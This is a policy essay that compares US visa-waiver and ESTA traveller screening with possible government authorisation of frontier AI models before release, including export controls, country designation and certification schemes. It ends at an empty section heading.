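# Visa Waiver and ESTA Screening as a Model for Authorising Frontier AI Systems Before Release

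## How visa waivers and ESTA work, and what releasing an AI model means

The Visa Waiver Program (VWP) lets nationals of 42 countries visit the United States for up to 90 days, for business or pleasure, without a visa. Since January 2009, these visitors have needed to obtain authorisation online through the Electronic System for Travel Authorization (ESTA) before they set out. The US government first approves a country, then checks each traveller from that country, mostly by computer, before the traveller boards. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency within the Department of Homeland Security, runs the traveller checks.

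A government could require similar approval before a company releases a frontier AI model, meaning a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The developer would apply, and the model would reach certain users or countries only after the government approved it. Whether this could work depends on how many parts of the travel system have a counterpart in AI. It also depends on how much it matters that anyone who holds a model's files can copy them, whereas a traveller can be in only one place at a time.

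### From pilot programme to online screening

Congress created the VWP in 1986 as a pilot limited to eight countries. The United Kingdom joined first, in July 1988, and Japan followed that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Adding Countries to the Visa Waiver Program* (2024). Membership had reached 29 by 1999, and Congress made the programme permanent in October 2000. Its aims were tourism and security, and it also greatly reduced the workload of US consulates. In the 2019 fiscal year, the last before the pandemic, the programme accounted for more than 22.9 million admissions, or 31% of all temporary visitor admissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Waiver Program* (2024).

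Of the 42 members in October 2024, 32 were European and seven were in the Asia-Pacific region. The others were Chile, Israel and Qatar. The government later added Romania and then removed it, so the total was again 42 in December 2026.

For its first two decades, the programme required no individual application. The government screened visitors from member countries using airline passenger lists and checks at the border. A law of August 2007, which carried out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission, required the Department of Homeland Security to build an electronic system to collect travellers' details in advance. An interim rule established ESTA in June 2008, and it became compulsory for visitors from all member countries on 12 January 2009. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2015) replaced the interim rules with a final one in the summer of 2015, after six years of operation. The requirement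 at first applied only to arrivals by air and sea, but it has also covered land crossings since October 2022.

### One traveller, three decisions

A German engineer flying from Frankfurt to Chicago for a week of meetings does not need a visa, because Germany belongs to the Visa Waiver Program. Instead, she fills in the ESTA application with her name, date of birth, citizenships, passport number, parents' names, employer and an address in the United States, and pays the fee. CBP's system compares her answers with several databases, including the US government's terrorist watchlist and Interpol's list of lost and stolen passports. She will usually get a decision almost at once. If she is approved, she may travel to the United States as often as she likes for two years, or until her passport expires if that comes sooner. If she is refused, she can still apply for a visa at a US consulate, where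 an officer will look at her case in more depth.

At Frankfurt, the airline then decides whether to let her board. Carriers in the programme are responsible for checking that ESTA travellers hold current documents, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2025). The airline also sends CBP the passenger list before the aircraft doors close, and CBP checks the names against security databases again. A traveller without authorisation cannot board, whatever the reason she lacks it.

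The third decision comes in Chicago, where a CBP officer inspects the engineer and decides whether to admit her. The officer is the first US official she has met. Her ESTA approval does not bind the officer, who can refuse her entry and send her home. The Congressional Research Service states that eligibility to travel and admissibility are separate findings, and that this is also true for people who arrive with a visa.

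These decisions rest on different evidence. The ESTA decision uses what the applicant typed and what the databases happen to contain. The airline has the passport and the passenger. The officer in Chicago has a person who can answer questions, along with fingerprints and a photograph. ESTA is the least thorough of the three checks, which is acceptable because a fuller inspection follows. An advance check on an AI model could be equally quick and shallow only if somebody made a further decision later, while refusal was still possible. Otherwise, the advance check would also have to do the job of the inspection in Chicago.

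### Visa, visa waiver, ESTA and preclearance

A visa is permission that a State Department officer at a consulate gives to a person. The applicant generally attends an interview, and the officer must search background databases for grounds to refuse the visa. A visitor on an ordinary business or tourist visa may be admitted for six months and can apply to stay longer or change immigration status.

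A visa waiver lets people of a whole nationality visit without a visa, but on stricter terms. They can stay for 90 days, which can be extended only in an emergency and by no more than 30 days, and they can rarely switch to another status. Nationality alone is no longer enough to qualify. Since December 2015, the law has required most people who have been in Iran, Iraq, Syria or certain other countries since March 2011 to apply for a visa, even if they hold a German or Japanese passport.

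ESTA screens individuals who want to travel under the visa waiver. Countries covered by the waiver must let Americans visit on similar terms. The Congressional Research Service explains that if those governments had come to see ESTA as effectively a visa, they might have started to require visas from Americans. ESTA's designers therefore had to keep it visibly less demanding than a visa application, and the Department of Homeland Security weighed each piece of information it wanted against that risk.

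In preclearance, US officers carry out the full border inspection before departure at a small number of foreign airports, including Dublin, and the passenger lands in the United States much like someone on a domestic flight. Preclearance moves the third decision earlier, whereas ESTA adds an earlier, weaker one. The term is used loosely, and even the Congressional Research Service describes ESTA as "preclearance to board a flight". In AI policy, it usually means government clearance before a model's release. That clearance could resemble a two-minute database search or a complete inspection, and much of the disagreement over such schemes is about which it would be.

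### The fee and the social media proposal

ESTA was free until September 2010, when U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began to charge $14. The fee rose to $21 in May 2022 and to $40 on 30 September 2025, under the tax and spending law of that July. CBP's *CBP Immigration Fees Required by HR-1 for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) divides the $40 into parts of $17, $10 and $13, with yearly increases for inflation. Only the $10 part covers the cost of the service. Rejected applicants pay only that part, which was $10.27 at the rates that applied from January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Immigration Fees Inch Up for Inflation Under New HR-1 Law*. The full fee has been $40.62 since 16 October 2026.

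The form also has an optional question about social media accounts. On 10 December 2025, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) proposed requiring applicants to provide their social media from the past five years, citing a January 2025 executive order on vetting foreigners. The notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Revision; Arrival and Departure Record (Form I-94)* (2025), was open for public comment until 9 February 2026. CBP also proposed collecting, "when feasible", ten years of email addresses, details of close relatives, and biometrics including fingerprints and DNA. Applicants would have to use a phone app instead of the website, because CBP believed some were deliberately uploading poor passport photographs to defeat its face comparison.

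Nearly a year later the question was still optional, according to CBP's frequently asked questions page, last modified on 23 November 2026 and quoted by van der Velde (2026) in *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal*. A change to a federal form normally requires two public notices and then approval by the White House budget office. On 3 December van der Velde searched for the second notice and found none. CBP had proposed a similar requirement in 2021 and published the second notice in February 2022, but dropped the idea during the budget office's review, which ended in May 2023.

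The government may also narrow the current proposal before it takes effect. The Argentine newspaper El Litoral's *Estados Unidos revisa exigencias digitales* (2026) reported in May that a review had begun amid worries about tourism and investment. The same month a CBP official, Matt Davies, told a travel industry conference that the plan was "not focused on everyone". How much visitors had to disclose would depend on their other answers, and Davies did not expect a final version before late 2026. A separate State Department requirement, which does not affect ESTA, is already in force for some visa applicants. Since 1 October foreign journalists, among others, have had to set their profiles to public when they apply, as IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) reported.

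As the episode shows, a question added to any mass screening system might help catch someone, but every applicant has to answer it. U.S. Customs and Border Protection expects about 14.5 million ESTA applications a year, each taking 22 minutes. Every added question also makes the waiver more like the visa it was meant to replace.

### What it means to release a model

A frontier AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. There are billions of them or more, and training adjusts them until the model produces useful output. To run the model, a computer turns the user's request into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations, and turns the result into text, images or commands. Anyone who has the weights, suitable chips and fairly standard software can run the model without the developer's help, and can also copy the file.

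Most people use AI models through hosted access, without ever having the weights. They send requests over the internet through a website, an app or an interface for other software, and the model runs on computers owned by the provider or a cloud company. Because each request passes through a point that one of these companies controls, the provider can ask who the customer is, refuse requests from a particular country, keep records, filter answers, and change or withdraw the model at short notice.

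In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model privately and train it further on other data, which can remove the developer's safeguards. The developer may attach legal terms, but it does not see how people use their copies and cannot recall those copies. People often use "open source" as a synonym for "open-weight", but stricter definitions also require things such as the training code and enough information about the training data for others to build an equivalent model.

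Developers can also widen access in steps, which is called staged release. Between February and November 2019, OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, in order of increasing size and watched for misuse along the way. More often, developers give access to staff first, then to invited testers, a few business customers, and finally the public. If something goes wrong, they can move a hosted model back a stage, but they can't do this once the weights are public.

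"Before release" is a less exact phrase than "before boarding". A traveller boards at a known time, through a door staffed by the airline. A company may use a model internally for months, then give it to a dozen partner firms before announcing it publicly. It may later replace the weights and keep the product's name. A rule that requires approval before release must specify which of these moments counts as release, and that choice determines how much use goes unchecked. If the rule applies only to general availability, it doesn't cover earlier use by the company and its partners. If it applies to every change of weights, the authority could receive a stream of applications for minor updates.

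### Notification, registration, authorisation and licensing

Notification is the mildest form of government involvement in a model's release. The developer tells an authority that the model exists, or is about to be released, and may go ahead without waiting for a reply. Similarly, a CBP app lets departing visitors report that they have left the country. Registration goes further, because the authority enters the model in an official record, perhaps with the name of the responsible company and a description of the model's tests. The I-94 form, the government's record of a foreign visitor's arrival and departure, is the equivalent for people. A register helps officials find out later what was released and by whom, but it can't prevent a release unless the authority can refuse an entry and the law forbids release without one. A register with both of those features is effectively an approval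 system.

Authorisation means that the developer needs approval for a particular model before releasing it. ESTA is an authorisation in this sense. If the authority does not respond, the developer can release the model under a notification rule but not under an authorisation rule. A mixed rule could require the developer to notify the authority and wait a fixed number of days, then allow release if the authority has not objected. Having to wait for approval hardly affects most ESTA applicants, because the answer usually arrives within moments. But if the authority needed weeks to examine an AI model, its backlog alone would keep products off the market.

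In the usual regulatory sense, a licence is held by whoever carries on an activity, and it brings continuing duties, inspections and the possibility of losing it. The closest equivalent in the travel system is the authorisation that carriers need to bring VWP visitors by air or sea. Under a licensing system, an AI developer would need a licence to release any model but might release many under the same one. In export-control law, a licence is permission to make a specific shipment or transfer, which is closer to what authorisation means here.

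## Who or what would be screened: the model, the developer, the user or the country

A government that required approval before an AI model's release would have to decide who or what to screen. With ESTA the choice is obvious, because the same person fills in the form, boards the aircraft and might cause trouble after landing. With AI, the developer would fill in the form, the model would become available in other countries, and a user might do the harm, perhaps in a country whose government had no part in the decision. A scheme could screen the developer, the model, the user or the country.

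| In the traveller's place | Who applies | Who decides | What the check covers | What a refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | A regulator or testing body | What the model can do, and how well its safeguards hold | Release of that model |
| The developer | The company | A licensing authority | Security, testing practice, ownership, past conduct | Release of any frontier model by that company |
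| The user | The customer, usually through the provider | The provider, a government, or both | Identity, nationality, employer, purpose | Use by that person or organisation |
| The receiving country | Its government, or a company that wants to export there | The government of the country of origin | Alliances, security, risk of diversion to a third country | Supply to everyone in that country |

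A government could also combine these checks, as the travel system does with the country, the traveller and the airline.

### The model or its developer

In the spring of 2026 the White House was considering a check on models. Kevin Hassett, director of its National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later appeared to soften that position. The Center objects that technical decisions inevitably become political once a release depends on the government's permission.

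How serious that objection is depends on whether the examiner can refuse. OpenAI proposed a scheme in which an evaluator would examine a model but could not block its deployment. Eight days later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under which the government could block or later reverse the deployment of a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as the sharpest difference between the two plans. Only Anthropic's plan is an authorisation in the sense that ESTA is. The Institute also points out that most of what OpenAI's scheme would need does not exist yet, including definitions of which models it covers and organisations able to assess them.

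An industry body could be the examiner instead of a government department. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* suggests that elected leaders should decide how much risk to tolerate and leave oversight to industry bodies under government supervision, as in finance and electric power. In either case, the FDA and FAA comparisons imply a long examination of a product by specialists, which is much closer to the inspection in Chicago than to ESTA.

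Screening the developer would mean fewer applications. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so an authority would deal with only a few companies and could get to know each of them well. A licence for the company could also cover its internal use of a model before release.

The drawback of licensing developers is that a careful company can still train a model with abilities nobody expected. Officials might also hesitate to refuse a licence over one bad product, because refusal would stop all of the company's frontier releases. A developer's licence works more like the approval of a country for the VWP than like ESTA, because the authority approves the source and then applies less scrutiny to what comes from it.

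### The user or the receiving country

Screening users would operate most like ESTA, with a computer quickly checking large numbers of applicants against lists. It could work only for hosted access.

Developers already run small schemes of this kind, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, for cybersecurity specialists, whose work may require a model to do things that its safeguards would normally prevent. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects less to such tiers than to their lack of accountability. It is unclear who sets them, on what published criteria, and what someone who is refused access can do about it. The US government used a far cruder test in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

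Screening users does not examine the model. A model that gives dangerously wrong medical advice will give it to users with clean records too.

Checks on the receiving country are furthest along for the chips that run AI models. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology with military uses. On 19 November 2026 it began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Shipments to qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt. Singapore belongs to the VWP, but exporters generally need a licence to send the chips there, so approving a country for one purpose evidently doesn't settle whether to trust it for another.

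The same rule has a second test based on country. It restricts chips for data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) explains that customers could otherwise get around the limits on shipping chips by renting them remotely in a third country. An export rule for hosted models would face the same problem, so it would have to consider both where the service goes and who is behind the account.

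### Entry control and exit control

A more basic difference is that ESTA screens people entering the United States, while these chip rules are export controls, which restrict technology leaving it. Both are meant to protect the United States, but export controls are aimed at what people elsewhere might do with American technology. The equivalent for people would be an exit permit, which the Soviet Union required its own citizens to have before they could go abroad.

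Entry and exit controls address different risks, so the same model could pass one and fail the other. Officials in the destination country want to know whether the model will cause harm there, while officials in the country of origin want to know who will obtain it and whether they could use it against that country. A foreign bank that wants to repair its systems might welcome a model that is very good at finding software flaws, but the country of origin might block its export because of that same ability. A model that gives poor legal advice in Portuguese is a problem for Brazil but gives the United States little reason to refuse an export.

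Ruth Ellen Wasem's *The US Visa Waiver Program* (2017) describes how policymakers after the attacks of 11 September 2001 used the programme's popularity to require biometric passports and obtain more intelligence from member countries. They could do this because the United States controlled the visa-free entry that other countries wanted. With AI, the United States again controls something that others want, but as an export, and receiving countries have to look for something to offer in return. The Economist suggests that a country with land and electricity could host data centres in exchange for a developer's promise of the same models that Americans get. It also says that a country which buys a lot from American AI companies gives them a reason to lobby against restrictions.

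A receiving country can also get its models elsewhere. RUSI expects the restrictions of June 2026 to push governments towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese, and mentions that Singapore's national programme is already building on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. ESTA doesn't have this problem in the same form. A tourist whom the United States turns away may go to Canada instead without making the United States less safe. But if a country that cannot get an American model adopts a Chinese one, it still gets the capability that the American exit control was meant to withhold.

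An exit control can apply inside the country. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Gilad Abiri and Dimitry Kochenov argue in *Banned From the Future* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that this makes the border travel with the foreigner, "inscribed on her passport". They write that an ordinary export control takes effect when a good or a file leaves the country, but the deemed export rule can apply to a transaction that takes place entirely in Palo Alto.

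The closer match to ESTA is a country's rule on which models companies may offer within its borders. China has such a rule. Its algorithm registry became a licensing system as regulators began to withhold approval, according to the James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group that is wary of pre-release vetting. The EU's AI Office has the power to evaluate general-purpose models offered in the EU, including American ones. Hassett's idea is harder to classify, because the United States would be both origin and destination for an American model released to Americans. Such a rule would involve no border and would resemble product regulation.

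### A US model offered in Japan

Suppose an American developer has a new hosted model, and an insurance company in Osaka wants to use it to process claims. Both rules in this example are hypothetical.

Under a rule run by the model's country of origin, here the United States, the developer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and names the customer, a Japanese insurer, and the intended use. Officials look at whether Japan is an acceptable destination, who owns the insurer, and whether it might pass its access on to someone in China. If they refuse, the insurer goes without the model while its American competitors keep it. The Japanese government can complain to Washington, but it isn't a party to the application. If they approve, the insurer has still learned very little about the product, because nobody has had to check whether the model understands Japanese insurance contracts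 or whether its safeguards work when a user writes in Japanese.

Under a destination-run rule, the developer applies to a ministry in Tokyo and gives officials test results, or access to the model so they can run their own tests. Examiners would look at things like the Japanese contracts and the Japanese-language safeguards. If they refuse the application, the developer may not offer the model to anyone in Japan, including the Tokyo office of an American bank, but can still sell it in the United States.

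The ministry would find its rule hard to enforce, because it has little power over a developer with no office or staff in Japan, and a determined user could disguise where a request comes from. Developers might also skip a country to avoid another round of tests, whereas most travellers put up with ESTA because they want to visit the United States. Japan's market is probably large enough for the ministry to insist on testing. In a smaller country, the main effect of the same rule might be to delay access to models that neighbouring countries already had.

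The rules would also cover different people. Suppose a Japanese engineer works in California and an American lives in Osaka. An American rule based on nationality would cut off the engineer but not the American. An American rule based on location would do the reverse. A Japanese entry rule would apply to the American, and to the engineer only when she returned to Japan.

If both governments had rules, the developer would need both approvals, just as a Soviet citizen going abroad needed an exit permit and usually a host-country visa. Neither government would have to accept the other's findings, but sharing them might save work. American officials could more easily make an American developer open its records, and Japanese officials would know more about how people in Japan use the product.

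### AI as an immigrant

No published proposal for AI appears to be modelled on ESTA itself. Several writers have compared AI with migrants, but mostly to make a point about jobs, culture or power.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AIs to immigrants in a talk at Davos on 20 January 2026 (World Economic Forum, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He told the audience that their countries would soon face an immigration crisis of millions of AIs, able to "travel at the speed of light without any need of visas". He said these immigrants would bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers, but would also take jobs, change the culture, and probably be loyal to a company or government in China or the United States. He also said that the United States encourages other countries to close their borders to human immigrants while opening them wide to American AI.

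This is the destination country's point of view, and an entry control might try to address the worry about foreign loyalty. Harari, however, was leading up to the question of whether countries should recognise AIs as legal persons. The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) quotes one of his examples, in which the United States grants legal personhood to millions of AIs, which begin to run companies, and other countries must decide what to do about them. A visa system for models would not answer that question, because it determines which models may enter a country, not their legal status afterwards.

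In The New Daily's *The invisible migrants reshaping Australian work* (2026), the psychologist Joel Pearson calls AI agents the largest foreign workforce ever to enter the Australian economy and asks why politicians who campaign against immigration have no policy on them. The article begins with a 24-year-old medical receptionist in Sydney whose employer dismissed her and three colleagues and asked them to help set up the system replacing them. Pearson proposes that companies report quarterly when they replace staff with AI, that the government put a levy on AI subscriptions, and that employers keep routes open for junior workers, none of which involves stopping an AI system at the border.

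*AI: Artificial Immigrants* (Grace, 2026) takes the comparison between AI systems and immigrants furthest. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, goes through conservatives' fears about immigration, from low wages to the eventual loss of political control, and argues that they describe advanced AI well, whether or not they are fair to human migrants. Grace writes that foreigners at least share a great deal with the people they join because they are human, while the values of AI systems could be radically alien.

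The immigrants in all three comparisons come to work and to stay. ESTA travellers are not allowed to do either, so the natural counterpart in immigration law would be a work permit or permanent residence. Governments require much more from applicants for those than from tourists.

The comparison also appears in American party politics. Joe Allen, an ally of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, spoke of "algorithmic immigrants" five times in a debate in Dallas, according to Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’*. He attacked data centres, which he called an incubator for them, and the American companies that use these centres to train what he sees as replacements for American workers. Such models start out inside the country, so an entry control would never screen them.

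## Approving countries: entry criteria, shared information and removal

People can apply for ESTA only if the US government has approved their country for the VWP, a decision called designation. Designation lets the government check millions of visitors lightly because it has already examined the state that issues their passports.

The Secretary of State first formally nominates the country. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then does a final review, certifies that the country meets every requirement, and designates it in consultation with the State Department. ESTA opens to the country's nationals some time later. For example, DHS designated Israel on 27 September 2023, and Israelis could apply from 19 October. Since December 2024, DHS has announced new members on its website instead of amending the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, for each one.

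### What a country must do to join

The requirements come from several laws passed between 1986 and 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service, a country must, among other things:

- have had less than 3% of its nationals' applications for US visitor visas refused in the previous fiscal year, or a lower average over two years;
- issue electronic passports that contain a biometric identifier;
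- report lost and stolen passports, directly or through Interpol, within 24 hours of learning of the loss;
- share information on whether its nationals travelling to the United States pose a threat;
- take back its nationals within three weeks of a final US removal order;
- let Americans visit on similar terms.

DHS must also judge that the country's membership would not compromise US security or law enforcement. This judgement is open-ended, so a country that passes every other test can still be refused.

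Most of these requirements concern the government's conduct, and some supply the data that ESTA uses. A search for a stolen passport finds nothing if the issuing country never reported the theft. Wasem calls the programme's two sides symbiotic, because screening individuals depends on the depth of intelligence member countries provide.

An information-sharing agreement can fail to flag a dangerous traveller even when both countries follow it. In 2022 a British man travelled to Texas under the VWP and took four people hostage in a synagogue. A DHS official later told a Senate committee that the man had a history of several criminal and potentially terrorism-related dealings with the British authorities, but that none had met the threshold for sharing information with the United States.

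### Why the refusal rate is a poor proxy

The 3% rule is meant to predict how many of a country's nationals would stay illegally if they no longer needed visas. Some legislators wanted to use the overstay rate instead (the share of visitors who stay longer than permitted), but the government had no reliable figures for it. The figures have improved since, although a visitor who flies in and leaves by land may still appear to have overstayed.

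Wasem reports that critics call the 3% threshold arbitrary. They also object that the refusal rate depends on consular officers' decisions. US law presumes that most visa applicants intend to settle, and the most common reason for refusal is that the applicant has not proved otherwise. The refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about terrorism or crime. A government could also lower it by persuading weaker applicants not to apply, without any change in how visitors behave. Once a country has joined, the rate becomes much less meaningful because most of that country's travellers stop applying for visitor visas.

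Congress briefly relaxed the rule. From October 2008, DHS could admit a country with a refusal rate of up to 10% if the rate was falling, few of its visitors overstayed, and it met all the security requirements. Eight countries joined this way by the end of the year: the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovakia and South Korea. Congress had in effect accepted a weaker test of countries in exchange for a new check on each traveller, and nationals of these eight had to use ESTA from the day their country joined, before it became compulsory for the older members.

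The power to waive the rule lapsed in July 2009 because the government had not built the biometric exit system that the law required. All eight countries were still members in October 2024, so the 3% rule had probably excluded some acceptable candidates. Poland missed the 2008 round. President Obama made its admission a priority in 2010 but could not waive the rule without Congress, and Poland joined only in 2019.

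In the 2022 fiscal year, an estimated 1.32% of visitors from member countries overstayed, compared with 7.18% of business and tourist visitors from other countries. The government chose the members partly for their low risk, so the gap doesn't show that membership makes people leave on time. Israel and Qatar had rates of 0.89% and 1.31% that year, before either had joined.

### Reviews, penalties and removal

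DHS must review each member country at least every two years. The reviews can include inspections of airports, seaports, land borders and passport production sites. Few governments would normally let foreign officials examine these, so the inspections are a large part of what the United States gains from the programme.

The reviews have often been late. *Visa Waiver Program* (Government Accountability Office, 2011) found that DHS had not completed the latest reports on time for 18 of the 36 members, and more than half of these were over a year overdue. For two countries, DHS could not show that it had completed any report in the previous four years. Only half the members had signed all the required information-sharing agreements, and many of the signed agreements were not yet in operation. Almost all had agreed to report lost passports, but only half had agreed to share terrorist watchlists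 and give access to criminal records and biometric data.

GAO also found that US officials considered it undesirable to remove a country for failing to sign, so DHS had prepared milder measures. In 2023 it used one against Hungary, limiting Hungarians' ESTA approvals to one year and a single trip. US officials had complained that Hungary had given passports to many people abroad without properly checking their identities. DHS's *Hungary Electronic System for Travel Authorization Validity and Eligibility* (2025) restored the normal two years and multiple trips from 30 September 2025, on the ground that Hungary had dealt with the problem. A lighter measure applies to countries whose overstay rate exceeds 2%, which must run a campaign to inform their citizens of the rules.

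The United States has removed two established members. Argentina joined in 1996 and was removed in 2002, after an economic crisis led more Argentines to stay illegally. Others used the waiver to reach Canada, where more than 2,500 Argentines who had passed through the United States claimed refugee status between 1999 and 2001. Uruguay joined in 1999 and was removed in 2003, after a recession pushed its apparent overstay rate for air arrivals to more than twice the average. Both countries had qualified on past figures, but their economies then changed too quickly for reviews held every few years to track.

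Romania, by contrast, was removed without DHS naming a particular requirement it had failed. The Biden administration designated the country on 9 January 2025. The Trump administration paused the designation on 25 March, before Romanians could use it, and rescinded it on 2 May. DHS (2025) cited the new administration's focus on border and immigration security. Romania's visa refusal rate had been 11.4% in 2016, but it must have fallen below 3% before designation because that limit could not be waived. DHS said it might reconsider Romania if the country met the legal criteria.

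### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to designating countries for AI in January 2025, when its export-control bureau, BIS, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could receive advanced AI chips with few restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused. Each remaining country was limited to about 50,000 advanced chips over several years, plus separate allowances for small orders and approved data-centre operators.

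The rule also introduced the first US export control on AI model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, an amount no published open-weight model had reached, and exempted any model whose weights were public. Companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries could send controlled weights among those countries without applying for a licence, but would generally have needed one to send them elsewhere. Customers in the middle group could still use American models through hosted access, because the rule controlled only transfers of weights.

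Whether the control applied depended on the amount of computing used in training, and most of what followed depended on the destination and the location of the company's headquarters, so nobody would have had to examine what a particular model could do. US encryption rules also give easier terms to certain countries, and the BIS rule that now requires licences for chips sent to Singapore and Brazil is likewise based on both location and ownership.

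Seventeen of the 18 allies were VWP members, the exception being Canada, whose citizens generally don't need a visa. But 25 other VWP members were in the middle group, among them Israel, Poland, Portugal, Singapore and Switzerland. The rule also split the European Union, with 10 member states in the top group and 17 outside it. A country that the United States trusts to issue reliable passports may still have weak export controls, so the two lists need not match. But the rule was less clear than the VWP about what a country such as Poland would have had to do to join. The VWP has a published threshold for refusals, and in 2005 the Bush administration gave 13 aspiring members "road maps" to the criteria. Ten of them had joined by 2024. The Diffusion Rule explained in general terms why BIS trusted the top group, but it set no score that another country could reach to join it.

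It did offer middle-group countries a smaller reward. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States could have its chip limit doubled.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The bureau said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It is therefore unknown whether the country groups would have limited diversion or led governments to tighten their controls.

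### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposed a more international system. An international organisation would set minimum standards for regulating AI and check whether each jurisdiction applied them. It would certify governments and leave them to regulate their own developers. Participating countries would refuse imports of products that used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and might also refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions.

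This resembles the VWP in that a certifier would inspect a country's AI regulator so that others could be less suspicious of each model. DHS similarly inspects a country's passport production and border controls so that it can be less suspicious of each passport holder. Certification would test whether a country properly supervises the technology it produces, whereas the test under the Diffusion Rule was whether a country could safely receive American technology. The certification test is closer to what a destination country running an entry control would want to know.

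The proposal draws on existing arrangements in civil aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which prevented Mexican airlines from adding new routes to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. This is good evidence that certification can change a government's conduct when its companies badly want access to a market.

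The import ban would be harder to enforce for AI than for aircraft. An airliner has a registration number and can be checked when it lands, but an insurance policy or a piece of software may carry no visible sign of which model helped produce it, so customs officers would depend on the seller's declarations. An international certifier would also have to assess the largest producers, the United States and China, whereas the VWP never has to assess the United States itself. The certifier's other members might be unwilling to cut off either country.

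### Credentials for shipments through Panama

Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, is developing a narrower arrangement. On 12 August 2026 the State Department announced plans to commit up to $50 million to a system of digital credentials for shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The system would record where goods came from and speed their passage through participating countries. It will start as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities, and the department would extend it to other partners if that goes well.

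Panama is not in the Visa Waiver Program. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said the department chose Panama after he visited in May, because the country was interested. About 3% of the world's maritime trade passes through the Panama Canal, so a working system there could cover many shipments quickly.

The credential applies to a shipment, so it is closer to ESTA than to country designation, although only partner countries can use it. VWP members pay for their own passports and databases to gain access, whereas the United States is offering to pay for this system. The pilot covers only physical goods. Customs officers in Panama could check a crate of chips against its credential, but a developer can send a model's weights abroad over the internet without using a port.

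### What could replace the refusal rate

A country-approval scheme for AI would need criteria that an outsider could check. Several VWP requirements suggest such criteria. The measures below are illustrations, and no government has adopted them as a set.

| VWP requirement or measure | Possible AI counterpart | What an inspector could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Secure passports | Secure storage of model weights | Share of data centres where hired testers fail to steal a dummy file |
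| Reporting lost passports within 24 hours | Reporting stolen weights and serious incidents | Time between discovery and report |
| Sharing data on suspects | Sharing data on buyers who evade controls | Share of requests answered, and how quickly |
| Low overstay rate | Little diversion of chips | Share of sampled chips found at their declared location |
| Taking back nationals | Helping to withdraw a hosted model | Time local hosts take to shut it down in a drill |

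Weight security is probably the easiest criterion to define. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. The levels apply to individual organisations, however, and only one or two companies in a country may hold a frontier model's weights, so the country's rating could depend on a single building. Inspectors would also have to consider the law, since a well-guarded data centre is little protection if the government can order the company to hand over the weights.

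Requiring a country to show a low number of incidents would give its regulator a reason not to look for them, and a country with no reports might be safe or merely inattentive. Speed of reporting is a better measure, particularly if inspectors compare official reports with companies' own records. The scheme would also have to define what governments must report, because the synagogue case shows how much can fall below a reporting threshold.

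A country's enforcement record is similarly ambiguous, because few prosecutions for chip smuggling could mean little smuggling or little enforcement. Checking a random sample of chips would avoid this by measuring what happened to the chips, much as the overstay rate measures what visitors did. But the country would have to admit foreign inspectors, as VWP members do.

Small samples would make any of these percentages less reliable than they look. A large country's visa refusal rate is based on many thousands of applications. If inspectors checked only 30 shipments of chips, one missing shipment would give a diversion rate of 3.3% and exceed a 3% limit. Even if they checked 100 at random and found all of them in place, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3% (the upper limit, at 95% confidence, is estimated by dividing three by the number of clean checks). A sensible scheme would therefore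 use sampling to detect serious failures and rely more on inspecting the regulator's procedures. That would leave officials considerable discretion, and Romania's experience shows how they can use it.

### Would the prospect of membership change a country's conduct?

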